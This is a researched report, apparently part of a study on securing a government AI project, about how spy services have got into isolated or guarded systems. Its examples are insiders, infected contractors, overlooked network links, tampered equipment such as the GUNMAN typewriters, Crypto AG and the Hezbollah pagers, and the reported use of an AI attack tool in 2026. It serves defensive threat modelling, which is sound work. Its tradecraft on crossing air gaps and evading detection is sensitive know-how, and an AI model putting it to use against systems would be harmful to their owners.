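The FBI arrested Montes on September 21, 2001. It wanted to keep watching her in case she led it to other spies, but the DIA's director refused to have her still in place when bombing began in Afghanistan. A defense counterintelligence official told the inspectors that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky". She had spied for 16 years inside an intelligence agency, which is good evidence that a careful insider can outlast repeated checks, though it doesn't show how many do.

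### The engineer said to have reached Natanz

Besides taking information out of a protected system, as Montes did, a recruited insider can help get malware in. The machines that controlled Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, had no internet connection, but the Stuxnet worm still reached them. Two investigations have credited an agent of the Dutch intelligence service AIVD with helping it to do so.

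*Revealed* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) reported that the CIA and Israel's Mossad asked the AIVD for help in 2004. The agent in this account was an Iranian engineer who posed as a mechanic for a front company. He gathered information at Natanz that helped develop the worm, and he later helped get it inside. According to the Times of Israel, the account rested on four intelligence sources.

In January 2024 Modderkolk's newspaper, de Volkskrant, revised the account and identified the agent as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who lived in Dubai, did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. DutchNews' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) describes the two-year investigation, which drew on dozens of people, including 19 who work for the Dutch security services. The AIVD reportedly recruited van Sabben in 2005. Babel adds that a job with a transport company gave him the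 chance to deliver specialized equipment to Iran. He died in a motorcycle crash two years after the operation.

The account of how the worm got in changed too. According to Computable, de Volkskrant concluded that it most probably arrived through a water pump, not on a memory stick. Ralph Langner, who has analyzed Stuxnet in depth, told SecurityWeek that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". His objection doesn't rule out that van Sabben brought the code in some other way. SC Magazine reports that Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time, did not confirm the claim when de Volkskrant interviewed him.

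In its written answer to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Sneller (D66)* (2024), the Dutch government declined to comment on whether such reports are accurate. The parliamentary committee that oversees the secret services met ministers about the matter on January 18, 2024, and afterwards saw no reason to ask anything more, according to the Tweede Kamer's record. The ministers' account may have satisfied the committee, but that account remains secret.

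The two investigations share a reporter, so their agreement that the AIVD ran an agent is weaker support than two independent findings would be. An older report is more useful because Stuxnet's later fame cannot have influenced it. In late August 2008, nearly two years before Stuxnet became public, the Dutch newspaper De Telegraaf reported that the AIVD had recalled an agent who had infiltrated Iranian industry. *Sabotage! Dutch-style* (Lewis, 2008) found most of the story plausible. But the sabotage De Telegraaf described involved missile parts, and the passage Lewis quotes does not mention Natanz or a computer worm.

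Stuxnet reached an isolated plant, and van Sabben was a real engineer with business in Iran. Some Dutch involvement seems likely, given the number of sources, but van Sabben's role and the means of entry are unproven. Wouter Scherpenisse, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation*, cautions that even active participation by the AIVD is not certain. He also notes that, on de Volkskrant's account, the agent may not have known what he was planting. If so, he could not have revealed the operation under questioning, but he also could not have fixed anything that went wrong.

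Both versions do agree on how the agent got near the plant, which was by doing work or supplying equipment that the Iranians wanted.

### A person compared with an implant

An insider can explain which information matters, whereas someone outside has to sort through the files an implant copies. Fuchs, for example, could tell Soviet scientists which of the bomb's problems were hard and which solutions his colleagues took seriously. An insider can also memorize information and carry it across an air gap without a memory stick that a guard might find. Insiders also keep their access when computers are replaced, as Montes would have at the DIA.

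People have much less reach than implants, however. Montes looked up only subjects she could explain as part of her work, because she believed the agency could trace her searches. An implant with an administrator's permissions could have copied files from every computer in the building. Human spies also have to communicate with someone, and each meeting or message can expose them. Soviet officers reported Fuchs's wartime deliveries by cable, and investigators identified him from those cables five years later. MI5's surveillance found nothing during the months when he was in touch with nobody, much as a security team may miss an implant that sends no traffic.

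People can change sides, too. At Harwell, Fuchs grew uneasy and began to withhold information, and after he confessed he became a source for the other side. Igor Gouzenko, a GRU code clerk, defected in Canada in 1945 and helped set off the hunt for atomic spies that made it dangerous for Koval to stay in the United States. Other sources work for the rival state from the start. From 1978 to 1987 Cuba ran double agents against US intelligence, which discovered this only when a Cuban officer defected. An implant cannot change its loyalties, but a defender who finds one can leave it running and feed it false documents.

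A spy service that can get both a recruited insider and malware has good reason to use them together. The insider can find out which machine matters and get the code inside, and the code can then copy or alter far more than the insider could. In the 2019 account of Natanz, the agent identified what to target and got Stuxnet inside.

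## How have contractors and overlooked connections let attackers in?

Most firms that program, repair or supply a protected site are loyal to their customer. But an attacker who breaks into such a firm's computers can sometimes exploit its staff's access to the site without recruiting any of them.

### Why the firm is easier to reach than the site

The company that programs a secret plant's machines usually needs the internet, even if the plant doesn't. It takes orders by email, downloads software from manufacturers and sends engineers to several customers with the same laptops. It is also unlikely to be guarded by a security service, and it may advertise its best-known customers on its website.

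An isolated site lets a contractor's people and files in because it needs them. Guards can check an engineer's identity and scan the laptop for known malicious software, but they can't easily judge whether a new control program does what it should, since often only the contractor understands it. The contractor's work may also take the attacker's code straight to the right machine, because a control engineer's laptop gets plugged into the equipment that runs the process. Code on an office worker's memory stick tends to end up on an office computer and still has to find its target from there.

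Having many suppliers makes this worse. Suppose a site relies on 20 outside firms, and an attacker has a 5 percent chance of breaking into each within a year. If those chances are independent, the attacker has a 64 percent chance of getting into at least one, however good the site's own defenses are. But most of the firms would be of little use, so the attacker has to learn which ones work with computers that matter. The company that services the elevators, for example, may never touch one.

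The contractor route is also slow, as the printer technician example showed, and the firm may find the code and warn its customer.

### The five firms that Stuxnet infected first

The best-documented case is Stuxnet, the worm that reached the Natanz enrichment plant. Each copy recorded the computers it had passed through and when it had infected them. Researchers at the American security company Symantec collected 3,280 distinct copies, which together recorded about 12,000 infections. In a report updated in 2011, they traced them all to ten initial infections at five organizations with a presence in Iran.

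In November 2014, the Russian security company Kaspersky identified the five firms that Symantec had not named, after matching computer and network names in the worm's records to Iranian companies.

| Firm | Business | When the worm was introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Foolad Technic | Automation, mainly for steel and power plants | June 2009, April 2010 |
| Behpajooh | Industrial automation | June 2009, March 2010, May 2010 |
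| Neda Industrial Group | Industrial automation | July 2009 |
| Control-Gostar Jahed | Industrial automation | July 2009 |
| Kala Electric | Centrifuges | May 2010 |

The firms' line of work is the main reason researchers think the attackers chose them. Four built or programmed industrial control systems, and Stuxnet was designed to alter a particular kind of Siemens controller. The United Nations Security Council had sanctioned the fifth, Kala Electric, in December 2006 as a supplier to the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz. A worm released at random would be very unlikely to start at five such firms, or to return to two of them.

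Kaspersky also pointed out that a company like Foolad Technic would hold plans of many Iranian industrial sites. So the attackers may have wanted information from some of these firms as well as a way into Natanz.

It is less clear how the worm got into the firms. Stuxnet is famous for spreading on memory sticks, but one copy infected Foolad Technic only about 12 hours after its programmers finished building it. Kaspersky thought this was too little time for a memory stick to travel from the developers to Isfahan, where the firm is based. If the computer's clock was right, the attackers probably reached the firm over the internet, for example by email, and relied on physical delivery only for the last stage.

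Nobody has publicly shown which firm carried the worm into Natanz, or when. Symantec could study only the copies people sent it, so its records would not include a copy that someone took directly to the plant and that never left.

The infections at the five firms also don't explain how the operation first gained access. In 2013 Symantec described an older version of Stuxnet, which somebody had submitted to a malware-scanning service in November 2007, 19 months before the infection at Foolad Technic. That version spread only through the project files that engineers create with Siemens software. Contractors and their customers routinely exchange such files, so it could have entered through a contractor too. But the engineer who reportedly worked for Dutch intelligence could just as easily have brought it in.

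There is therefore strong evidence that the attackers deliberately infected contractors and that the worm reached an isolated plant. It is reasonable to infer that the worm got there through the contractors, but the public record doesn't quite prove it.

### South Korea's separated networks were joined

South Korea's military has an internal network, or intranet, that is supposed to have no connection to the internet. In the autumn of 2016 the military disclosed that hackers had broken into a server that distributed antivirus updates to its internet-connected computers. Officials thought the intranet was probably safe because it was separate. In December the Defense Ministry admitted that the hackers had also reached the intranet and had taken classified material. Malware had infected about 3,200 computers, some 700 of them on the intranet. The ministry blamed North Korea, which denied involvement.

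Investigators found that a server at a military data center was connected to both networks, so the hackers had no air gap to cross. Rhee Cheol-hee, a member of parliament's defense committee, later said that a connector linking the networks had stayed in place for more than a year after maintenance work.

A contractor had also unwittingly helped them earlier. According to the investigators, the hackers had broken into the company that supplied the military's antivirus software and used what they learned there to attack the update server. Antivirus software is particularly useful to control because it runs on nearly every machine with broad permissions, and its users expect it to receive new files all the time.

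In October 2017 Rhee said that the hackers had taken 235 gigabytes of data, including joint South Korean and American plans for a war with the North, and that the military had yet to identify about 80 percent of the data. These figures come from one politician, though the ministry had briefed him.

A forgotten connection can let attackers steal data much faster than they could with a memory stick. An implant that used 1 percent of a 64-gigabyte stick, carried out once a week, would need about seven years to remove 235 gigabytes. The hackers seem to have taken that much over a live connection within weeks or months, and they could review what they found before deciding what to take next.

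The owner of an isolated network has to keep checking that it is still isolated. A network that was isolated when it opened can lose that isolation when a technician links two machines to save time. The people responsible for it may still believe the air gap exists, and so may monitor the inside less closely. The owner can guard against this by tracing cables and testing whether a message can get from one network to the other, but a test that finds no connection doesn't show that there will be none the following month.

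### The American breaches of 2026

In late 2026, a series of reports described intrusions into CIA, FBI and US Air Force systems. The public evidence does not show that an attacker entered an isolated network in any of these cases.

#### The CIA's open-source system

In November the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US spy agencies, discovered a breach of a system their analysts use to study public and commercial information, such as news and satellite images. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) quotes a source familiar with the breach as saying that it involved no classified networks or information. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also cites a source who said that it did not affect classified systems. Both sources are anonymous and could be the same person.

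The system was far from isolated. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that such networks are hard to secure because they have to stay open to the public internet. He said a spy service would want to get into one because someone who can see what analysts search for can learn a good deal about American priorities and blind spots without opening a secret file.

Some headlines made the breach sound more serious. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* had a headline referring to "classified CIA, FBI systems", but the Reuters text beneath it calls the networks only "sensitive". Reuters also said it could not verify the *New York Times* report on which its story was based.

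#### The FBI's crime database

The FBI breach involved the National Crime Information Center, which holds records on wanted and missing people. Sources dated the attack to November 19, according to *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026). Local, state and federal agencies all use the database to share information. It is sensitive but far from isolated, and the number of outside offices that have to consult it gives an attacker many possible ways in.

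Nobody has said publicly which route the hackers used. ABC News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026) describes the hack as only apparent. *Patel mum on FBI crime info database hack, citing ongoing investigation* (Starks, 2026) reports that FBI director Kash Patel declined to give details because of the investigation. The bureau's other breach of the year was in September, when a hacking group called ShinyHunters got into its job site. Greig reports that police have made several arrests in that case.

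#### Artex and the link to China

On December 4 the *New York Times* reported that US officials now think hackers tied to China were most likely behind several of the breaches, including those at the CIA and FBI (summarized in Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). Some officials and experts also thought the same hackers had probably breached the Agriculture Department. This attribution is stronger than the early signs in November, but it still rests on officials' judgment, and the *Times* noted that it was unclear how serious the breaches were.

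The hackers reportedly used Artex, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer released for cyberdefense in the summer of 2026 and others adapted for attack. Its AI agents automate steps that once needed a person. According to Constantin, it typically launches many attacks on known flaws that the target has not yet fixed. The hackers could plausibly have entered the CIA and FBI systems this way, but no official has confirmed it for either.

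Isolated networks often run old software with known flaws, so a tool like this could do a lot of damage inside one, but it would first have to get in. Artex also relies on outside AI models, according to an FBI advisory that Constantin cites. Behind an air gap it couldn't reach a model on the internet, so the attackers would have to bring one in with it or find one already running inside. Joe Lin, who heads the American offensive cyber company Twenty, says that attackers who use such tools for speed give up stealth and depth. An intruder who hopes to stay in a closely watched network for years would want stealth and depth more than speed.

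#### The Air Force's Cloud One

Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud computing platform, combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Alphabet. It runs scores of applications for tasks such as pay, maintenance, tracking munitions and collating air defense data from across North America. According to AsiaOne's *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), which carries the Reuters report of November 27, staff discovered the intrusion within the previous month or so while upgrading the system.

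One of Reuters' sources said that the hackers had exploited a software flaw to reach the control plane, the part of a cloud platform that administrators use to manage the rest. In theory, someone with that access could check the status of military aircraft or follow the movement of spare parts. Reuters could not establish whether the hackers did any of this, which flaw they used, who they were or whether they took any data.

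The Associated Press published a milder account the next day. In ABC News' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026), an anonymous person familiar with the incident calls it a minor nuisance that affected no classified or mission-critical systems. Reuters' sources, however, said that officials had paused moving applications to the platform, blocked updates to those already there, and removed some users' administrator rights. Officials might have done this as a precaution, which would reconcile the two accounts, but these are extensive measures for a minor incident.

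The AP's source also dates the intrusion to early 2026. If that is right, and staff found it in October or November, it went undetected for roughly eight to ten months. Neither report establishes that the hackers were active throughout.

Cloud One depends heavily on contractors. The technology company SAIC was its main contractor until another, Leidos, took over in 2026, and four commercial companies supply the computing. But nobody has reported that the attackers who breached Cloud One came in through a supplier. The single source who described the entry blamed a software flaw.

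Neither report describes Cloud One as isolated. Its use of commercial suppliers doesn't show whether it is, since such companies also build separate systems for secret work. The breach does show that an attacker who reaches the management layer of a large shared platform may be able to see across many applications at once. The same would apply to an isolated platform if someone got in.

### Which cases are evidence about isolated networks

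Stuxnet is direct evidence that a state can get code into an isolated plant, and good evidence that contractors are a practical way to do it. But it is only one success, against a plant that depended on foreign control equipment and outside firms. A site that programmed its own machines would offer fewer such openings, though it would still depend on whoever supplied the machines.

The South Korean case is evidence about networks that their owners believe are isolated, not about real air gaps. But a foreign attacker can use a connection the owner doesn't know about, and an owner can rarely be sure that no one has added one. For a large network with many sites and frequent maintenance, an overlooked connection may be a more realistic danger than an elaborate method of carrying data across an air gap.

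The CIA breach is no evidence about isolated networks, because the system had to be open to the internet. The FBI database and Cloud One breaches are weak evidence, because published accounts don't describe either system as isolated, and how the attackers got in is either unconfirmed or based on one anonymous source. These breaches don't prove that hackers can now enter secret networks at will.

They are also poor evidence that the secret networks are safe. Anonymous people gave the assurances about classified systems within days of the news, while investigators were still working. South Korean officials gave a similar assurance in 2016 and withdrew it about two months later.

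## How has equipment been tampered with before delivery?

A site that lets in no outside engineers still has to buy its computers and printers from a supplier. A rival who alters a device before delivery doesn't have to cross the air gap, because the buyer carries the implant inside and plugs it in. But the implant still needs a way to communicate from inside the site.

### Altering a shipment, a design or a seller

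Supply-chain interdiction means secretly altering equipment between its maker and its user. A spy service has to know what machine the target has ordered, and the machine has to pass through a place where agents can open it unseen. It also helps to know which room the machine will end up in. Because only the target's machines are altered, someone can expose the operation by taking one apart and comparing it with an unaltered machine from the same factory. A late parcel or a damaged seal may also reveal the tampering.

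A service that secretly owns or influences the maker can build a weakness into the design. It has to work out years ahead whose products its rivals will buy, but it doesn't have to follow individual orders. Comparing two machines of the same model won't reveal the weakness, since both have it. The main risk of exposure comes from the maker's own engineers, who understand the product well enough to become suspicious.

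A service can also set up a front company and pose as the seller. It then has to know what the target wants, who buys it and what checks the buyer makes, and it has to make an offer good enough to win the order. The buyer can expose the front company by looking into its history or by noticing that the product doesn't perform as it should.

### The typewriters in Moscow

For about eight years, Soviet intelligence could read some of what American diplomats typed in the Soviet Union. Maneki (2012) reports in *Learning from the Enemy*, a US National Security Agency (NSA) history, that investigators found Soviet devices in 16 IBM electric typewriters, 13 at the embassy in Moscow and three at the consulate in Leningrad. The first was on its way to Moscow in October 1976 and the last in January 1984. Investigators saw no sign that any American had helped, and thought Soviet intelligence had most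 likely fitted the devices while Soviet customs held the typewriters. The installation would have taken a skilled technician about half an hour.

A typewriter has no network connection, so the device needed its own way to send information out. These models printed with a ball covered in raised letters, which small metal arms turned to the right position for each character. The Soviets replaced the arms with magnetic-tipped ones and hid a sensor in a solid-looking metal bar to detect which arms moved. The device reduced each character to four bits, stored eight characters and then sent them to a nearby listening post in a very short radio burst. Someone typing 60 words a minute strikes about five keys a second, so the device had to send only about 20 bits a second.

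Four bits allow only 16 values, so the listeners must have worked out some letters from context. The device also missed spaces and hyphens, because typing them did not move the ball.

The Soviets hid the bursts in the frequency band of their own television stations, and they could switch the devices off by remote control when inspectors came. Inspectors missed two chances to find the devices in 1978. They discovered an antenna in an embassy chimney but never worked out what it was for. A technician also examined typewriters but X-rayed only the motor and power parts, which the devices left unchanged because they ran on batteries.

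A warning from France led to the discovery. According to Crypto Museum, French intelligence found a similar device in a teleprinter at France's Moscow embassy in January 1983. The NSA learned of it that August, and its analysts concluded that anyone who had invested so much in the design would have made more. President Ronald Reagan approved a search, Project GUNMAN, in February 1984. The NSA replaced about ten tons of equipment at the US embassy and took the old machines back to Maryland. Most of the staff believed the replacement was an ordinary upgrade.

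About 25 people searched the equipment. On the evening of July 23, 1984, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch and X-rayed the whole machine. He later said he had found the device by luck. Many of the searchers had expected to find something in the cipher machines, but the Soviets had chosen a typewriter, which handled text before anyone encrypted it.

The Soviets may have had some idea which office each shipment of typewriters was for. The embassy needed 250 new ones, but the NSA could get only 50, so it replaced those in the most sensitive areas. Six of the 44 typewriters it took home contained devices, and inspectors then found seven more among those left behind. If the embassy had about 250 typewriters in all, the devices were roughly four times as common in the sensitive areas as elsewhere, though the numbers are small enough for this to be chance.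 Nobody knows how much secret material the Soviets obtained. The FBI could not reconstruct who had used the machines, because the State Department routinely destroyed such records every two years.

GUNMAN proves that an implant can report by radio for years from a machine with no connections. But Soviet intelligence was working in its own capital, where its government controlled the customs office and the buildings around the embassy. A spy service targeting a laboratory in a rival's country would have neither advantage, so keeping a receiver nearby would be much harder.

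### The cipher-machine maker that the CIA owned

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), published in the *Washington Post*, revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had secretly owned the company. The article draws on internal CIA and BND histories, whose authenticity officials did not dispute.

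The relationship began in 1951, when the founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved. In 1967 the company released a model whose inner workings the NSA had designed. The two agencies bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million and used a Liechtenstein law firm to hide their names, according to *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, the Daily Herald's reprint of Miller's article.

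Crypto AG sold secure encryption machines to friendly governments and rigged ones to everyone else. The machines disguised a message by combining it with a stream of characters that looked random. In the rigged models, the stream repeated often enough for NSA computers to find the pattern, which at times cut code-breaking from months to seconds.

The rigged machines needed no hidden transmitter because customers sent the encrypted messages themselves, by radio or cable, and the NSA intercepted them on the way. A security team searching for unexplained signals would have found none. The method worked only on messages the NSA could intercept, so a rigged machine that encrypted files inside one sealed building would have given the agency nothing.

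According to the CIA history, the operation at times supplied about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded, including in the 1980s. The NSA could read 80 to 90 percent of Iran's messages, according to the same history. The CIA had reason to celebrate the program, but American officials also relied on this material during crises. Bobby Ray Inman, who ran the NSA during the 1979 hostage crisis in Tehran, said he could answer President Jimmy Carter's questions about Iranian reactions about 85 percent of the time.

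Crypto AG's own engineers came closest to uncovering the secret. In 1977 the company fired one of them, Peter Frutiger, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. He had apparently repaired the Syrians' machines without permission. Mengia Caflisch, hired in 1978, designed an encryption method so strong that the NSA feared it could not break it. The company made fifty machines with her design before executives noticed, and it sold those to banks. The agencies then recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor whose reputation discouraged colleagues from asking questions. The agencies wanted flaws that standard statistical tests would miss and that would look like human error if anyone found them.

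Customers became suspicious too. Iran arrested the salesman Hans Buehler in 1992 and held him for nine months, though he did not know who owned the company. After he spoke to the press, at least half a dozen countries suspended or canceled their contracts. Iran resumed buying almost immediately. Many governments later kept their old machines because they never got around to replacing them.

The BND feared exposure and sold its share, leaving the CIA as sole owner from June 30, 1994, according to Crypto Museum. The CIA sold off the company's assets in 2018, 48 years after the purchase. The public did not have proof until 2020.

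The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG, because they suspected it had ties to the West. The operation shows that a company's ownership can stay hidden through decades of suspicion, but it is weak evidence that the method works against a rival's most carefully guarded projects. A state that can run such a project would probably be at least as cautious about its suppliers as the Soviet Union and China were.

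### The NSA's diverted shipments

In December 2013 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that the NSA was diverting new computers to secret workshops before their buyers received them. Computerworld's *NSA intercepts computer deliveries to plant spyware* summarizes the story, which relied on a top-secret document. The journalist Glenn Greenwald, who had access to documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, gave more detail in a book in May 2014. Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014) shows a photograph from one of the leaked documents, in which NSA staff open a box from the American network company Cisco.

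*Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal NSA newsletter article, describes how the agency intercepts servers and routers on their way to a target, installs "beacon implants", repacks the equipment and sends it on. A beacon is a small implant that contacts its owner once it is running, so that the owner can add more capable software. The article calls these operations some of the most productive carried out by the NSA's hacking unit.

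Its one example is equipment bound for Syria's state telecommunications company. The beacon made contact only after several months. The NSA had known who was buying the equipment and what it was for, but only then discovered that Syria's mobile phone network also ran over it. The agency began collecting records of who called whom and from where.

The article doesn't explain the delay. The Syrians may have taken that long to install the equipment, since someone who alters a shipment has to wait until the buyer uses it. Crypto AG had a worse delay in Nigeria, where a large sale had produced no intelligence after two years. The company sent a representative to investigate, and he found the machines in a warehouse in their original packaging.

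The Syrian equipment was part of the country's internet backbone, so the beacon could reach the NSA over the internet. On an isolated network, the same beacon's signal would not have reached the NSA. TIME's *The TAO of the NSA* reports that *Der Spiegel*'s documents also describe USB sticks with radio transmitters that send out stolen data. These could work behind an air gap much as the Soviet devices did.

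The newsletter is good evidence that the NSA used interdiction regularly. It doesn't include how many shipments the agency altered, how many implants never called back or how long the Syrian access lasted. Its purpose was to interest colleagues in the method, so it describes a success. A leak exposed the program, and no customer is publicly known to have found one of these implants before then.

### The disputed Supermicro chips

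In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to server circuit boards made in China for the American company Supermicro. According to its anonymous sources, the boards had reached Apple, Amazon and other companies. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt their denials. Bloomberg stood by its story.

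Nobody has publicly produced an altered Supermicro board. This counts heavily against Bloomberg's claim, because the chips would be physical objects and, by its account, many organizations had them. After GUNMAN, by contrast, NSA engineers had 16 typewriters to take apart, and the agency's museum now displays one of the metal bars. Investigators could have found the chips and classified the evidence, but without a board that outsiders can examine, the Supermicro story can't support any conclusion about what China has done. The better-documented cases already show that adding a component at a factory is plausible.

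### The pagers sold to Hezbollah

Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, used front companies to sell explosive pagers and walkie-talkies to Hezbollah, the Iran-backed armed movement in Lebanon. The operation showed that thousands of altered devices could get past a buyer who was watching for tampering, although Hezbollah is not a state and Mossad was not trying to read its messages with these devices.

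In CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*, two former agents described how Mossad tampered with devices sold to Hezbollah. Mossad began with walkie-talkies more than ten years before it used them, and Hezbollah bought over 16,000. It started work on pagers in 2022, after learning that Hezbollah was buying from the Taiwanese company Gold Apollo. Mossad made its own model and sold it under Gold Apollo's name, using a license obtained through shell companies. By September 2024, Hezbollah members carried about 5,000 of the pagers.

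Mossad invented a history for a product that did not exist. *How Hezbollah was fooled into purchasing explosive pagers* (2024), a Reuters investigation republished by The Times of Israel, describes fake online shops and forum posts praising the battery. A former Israeli intelligence officer told Reuters that buyers become suspicious if they look up a product and find nothing. The salesperson also kept lowering the price until Hezbollah's purchasing manager agreed.

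When the pagers arrived in February 2024, Hezbollah put them through airport security scanners, which raised no alarm. Each battery pack contained six grams of plastic explosive and a detonating material with no metal in it, so X-rays did not reveal them. Schneier's *More Details on Israel Sabotaging Hezbollah Pagers and Walkie-Talkies* quotes a press account that Israeli officials believe Hezbollah even took some pagers apart. At some point Hezbollah noticed that the batteries ran down too fast, but it kept handing out the pagers. Battery experts told Reuters that the pack held only a fraction of the power its weight implied, so simple measurements might have exposed the tampering.

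Israel set off the pagers on September 17, 2024, about seven months after delivery, and the walkie-talkies the next day. Reuters reported 39 people killed and more than 3,400 wounded. CBS gives slightly lower figures and says the dead included two children. The former agents said Mossad acted then because Hezbollah seemed to be growing suspicious. In November 2024, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had approved the pager operation, according to L'Orient Today's *Ex-Mossad agents detail how they built and sold explosive pagers to Hezbollah*.

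Pagers are built to receive radio messages, so Mossad could send them the command and needed no reply. An isolated server has no built-in radio receiver.

### What a careful buyer can change

After the diversions became public, Cisco offered to ship equipment to decoy addresses to hide the buyer from anyone watching the parcels (Schneier, 2015, *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*). This wouldn't hide the buyer from a spy service that can read Cisco's order records.

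Buying in bulk and choosing machines at random makes interdiction harder, even when the attacker knows who the buyer is. Suppose a project buys 1,000 identical servers and picks ten at random for its most secret work. If an attacker has altered five of the 1,000, the chance that at least one is among those ten is about 5 percent. Altering 50 raises the chance to about 40 percent. But if the buyer also takes apart 50 servers chosen at random, that sample would include at least one altered server about 93 percent of the time if 50 had been altered, and 23 percent of the time if five had. The attacker therefore has to choose between a low chance of reaching the secret work and a high risk of discovery.

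That calculation assumes that inspectors recognize an altered machine when they see one, which the technician in 1978 did not. At the start of GUNMAN, the NSA found that embassy equipment often did not match its diagrams, so it took apart and X-rayed the replacement machines before shipping them, to have a record for later comparison. Random selection also doesn't protect against a design flaw, which every unit has, and it would not have helped Hezbollah, whose seller had made the whole batch.

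Seals can show whether someone opened a machine on the way. For the shipment to Moscow, the NSA used plastic bags that it believed the Soviets could not copy, put microscopic marks on the staples and placed light sensors in the trailers to record when anyone opened a door. As far as the agency knows, nobody interfered with the shipment. Users also have to understand such measures. In 1984 an NSA chemist visited a US Navy ship where the man in charge of its encryption keys had taken them all out of their tamper-proof canister and said the plastic bags it came in were ideal for storing fish bait.

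Equipment made at home doesn't have to cross a foreign border before delivery, and the government can examine its design. Switzerland's experience partly supports this approach. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) summarizes the findings of a parliamentary committee, which was assured that Crypto AG had never sold weakened machines to the Swiss government. The committee attributed this in large part to the authorities' ability to inspect the machines and influence their design, which it thought possible only with suppliers that develop and build their products in Switzerland.

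Crypto AG was a Swiss company, but two foreign spy services owned it. Swiss intelligence learned this only in 1993, 23 years after the purchase. Another Swiss manufacturer sold insecure equipment to the federal government, which discovered the problem between 2002 and 2008 and took steps to fix it. The Swiss broadcaster SRF later identified the company as Omnisec and reported that its customers had included the Swiss secret services. A government AI project seeking SL5 protection would therefore need to know who controls its domestic suppliers as well as where they build their machines.

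## How long does hidden access last, and does using it shorten its life?

The best-known operations against guarded targets lasted from a few weeks or months to 48 years. These durations are hard to compare because the start and end dates mean something different in almost every case.

| Case | Known length | What the figure measures | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG's rigged machines | 48 years | CIA ownership of the company, 1970–2018 | The CIA sold the assets |
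| Snake, a Russian spying toolset | Nearly 20 years | Use against many targets, 2004–2023 | The FBI disabled it |
| Ana Montes | 16 years | Spying inside the DIA, 1985–2001 | Arrest |
| Soviet devices in typewriters | About 8 years | First altered machine to discovery, 1976–1984 | A French warning and a search |
| Klaus Fuchs | About 7 years | Spying, with interruptions, until 1949 | Decoded Soviet cables identified him |
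| ProjectSauron, a spying toolset | 4 years 3 months | First known activity to discovery, 2011–2015 | Unusual network traffic |
| Stuxnet | About 2.5 years | Earliest known copy to discovery, 2007–2010 | It spread too far |
| GoldenJackal at an embassy | 23 months | First to last detection, perhaps with a gap | Unknown |
| George Koval | 18 months | Work inside two atomic plants, 1944–1946 | He left |
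| Hezbollah's pagers | 7 months | Delivery to explosion, 2024 | Israel set them off |
| South Korea's military intranet | Weeks or months | Intrusion to discovery, 2016 | Investigation of a hacked server |

These figures measure different things, so an average of them would mean very little. The CIA owned Crypto AG for 48 years, during which the company gained and lost customers. Snake's operators moved it among many targets over its 20 years, while Montes spent her 16 years in one agency.

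The longest entry, Crypto AG, is a special case because its customers sent the messages out themselves, whereas a network intruder has to search for files and smuggle them out.

### ProjectSauron and Snake

In September 2015, a product from the Russian security company Kaspersky detected unusual traffic on a client's network. Researchers traced it to strange software in the memory of a server that handled the organization's logins, where it could read passwords. Kaspersky's report *ProjectSauron* dates the toolset to June 2011 or earlier and describes more than 30 infected organizations in Russia, Iran and Rwanda, including government bodies, military organizations and research centers. Kaspersky thought only a state could have supported the operation, but did not name one.

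ProjectSauron's developers built nearly every main component separately for each target and never reused its control servers. A security team that found it in one ministry therefore learned little that would help another ministry find it. Once installed, the main components stayed inactive until they received a command. The developers also seem to have studied earlier spying tools that researchers had exposed, and avoided many of the practices that led to their discovery.

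ProjectSauron reached air-gapped networks in a few cases, using memory sticks with a hidden compartment of several hundred megabytes. Kaspersky never found out how the attackers first entered any of the victims' networks, or how their code started running on the isolated machines. The figure of four years and three months covers all the victims together, so it doesn't show how long the attackers kept access to any isolated network. The attackers kept working until April 2016, seven months after Kaspersky first noticed them.

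Snake lasted much longer, mainly because its owners kept rebuilding it. Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) began developing it in late 2003 and was using it by 2004. According to *Hunting Russian Intelligence “Snake” Malware*, a 2023 advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, the FSB quickly changed Snake whenever security companies published details about it. If an infected computer stopped responding, FSB officers infected it again within days. The Justice Department says Snake sometimes survived a victim's efforts to remove it.

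But US investigators had been studying Snake and related tools for nearly 20 years, and had watched FSB officers run daily operations from a building in Ryazan. The FSB's mistakes helped them. Its developers used an encryption key that was too short, and in some rushed deployments its operators left readable names and comments in the code. The FBI learned to decode Snake's messages, and some victims let it keep monitoring the implant on their systems. In May 2023 the FBI sent commands that made Snake disable itself. Quartz quotes a senior FBI official saying the network had been "up and active" until the day before.

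Russia could use Snake for nearly 20 years, but nobody has said publicly how much of that time American officials were watching it. A state that follows a rival's AI project through an implant the rival is watching could be worse off than one with no access, because the rival can choose what the spying state sees.

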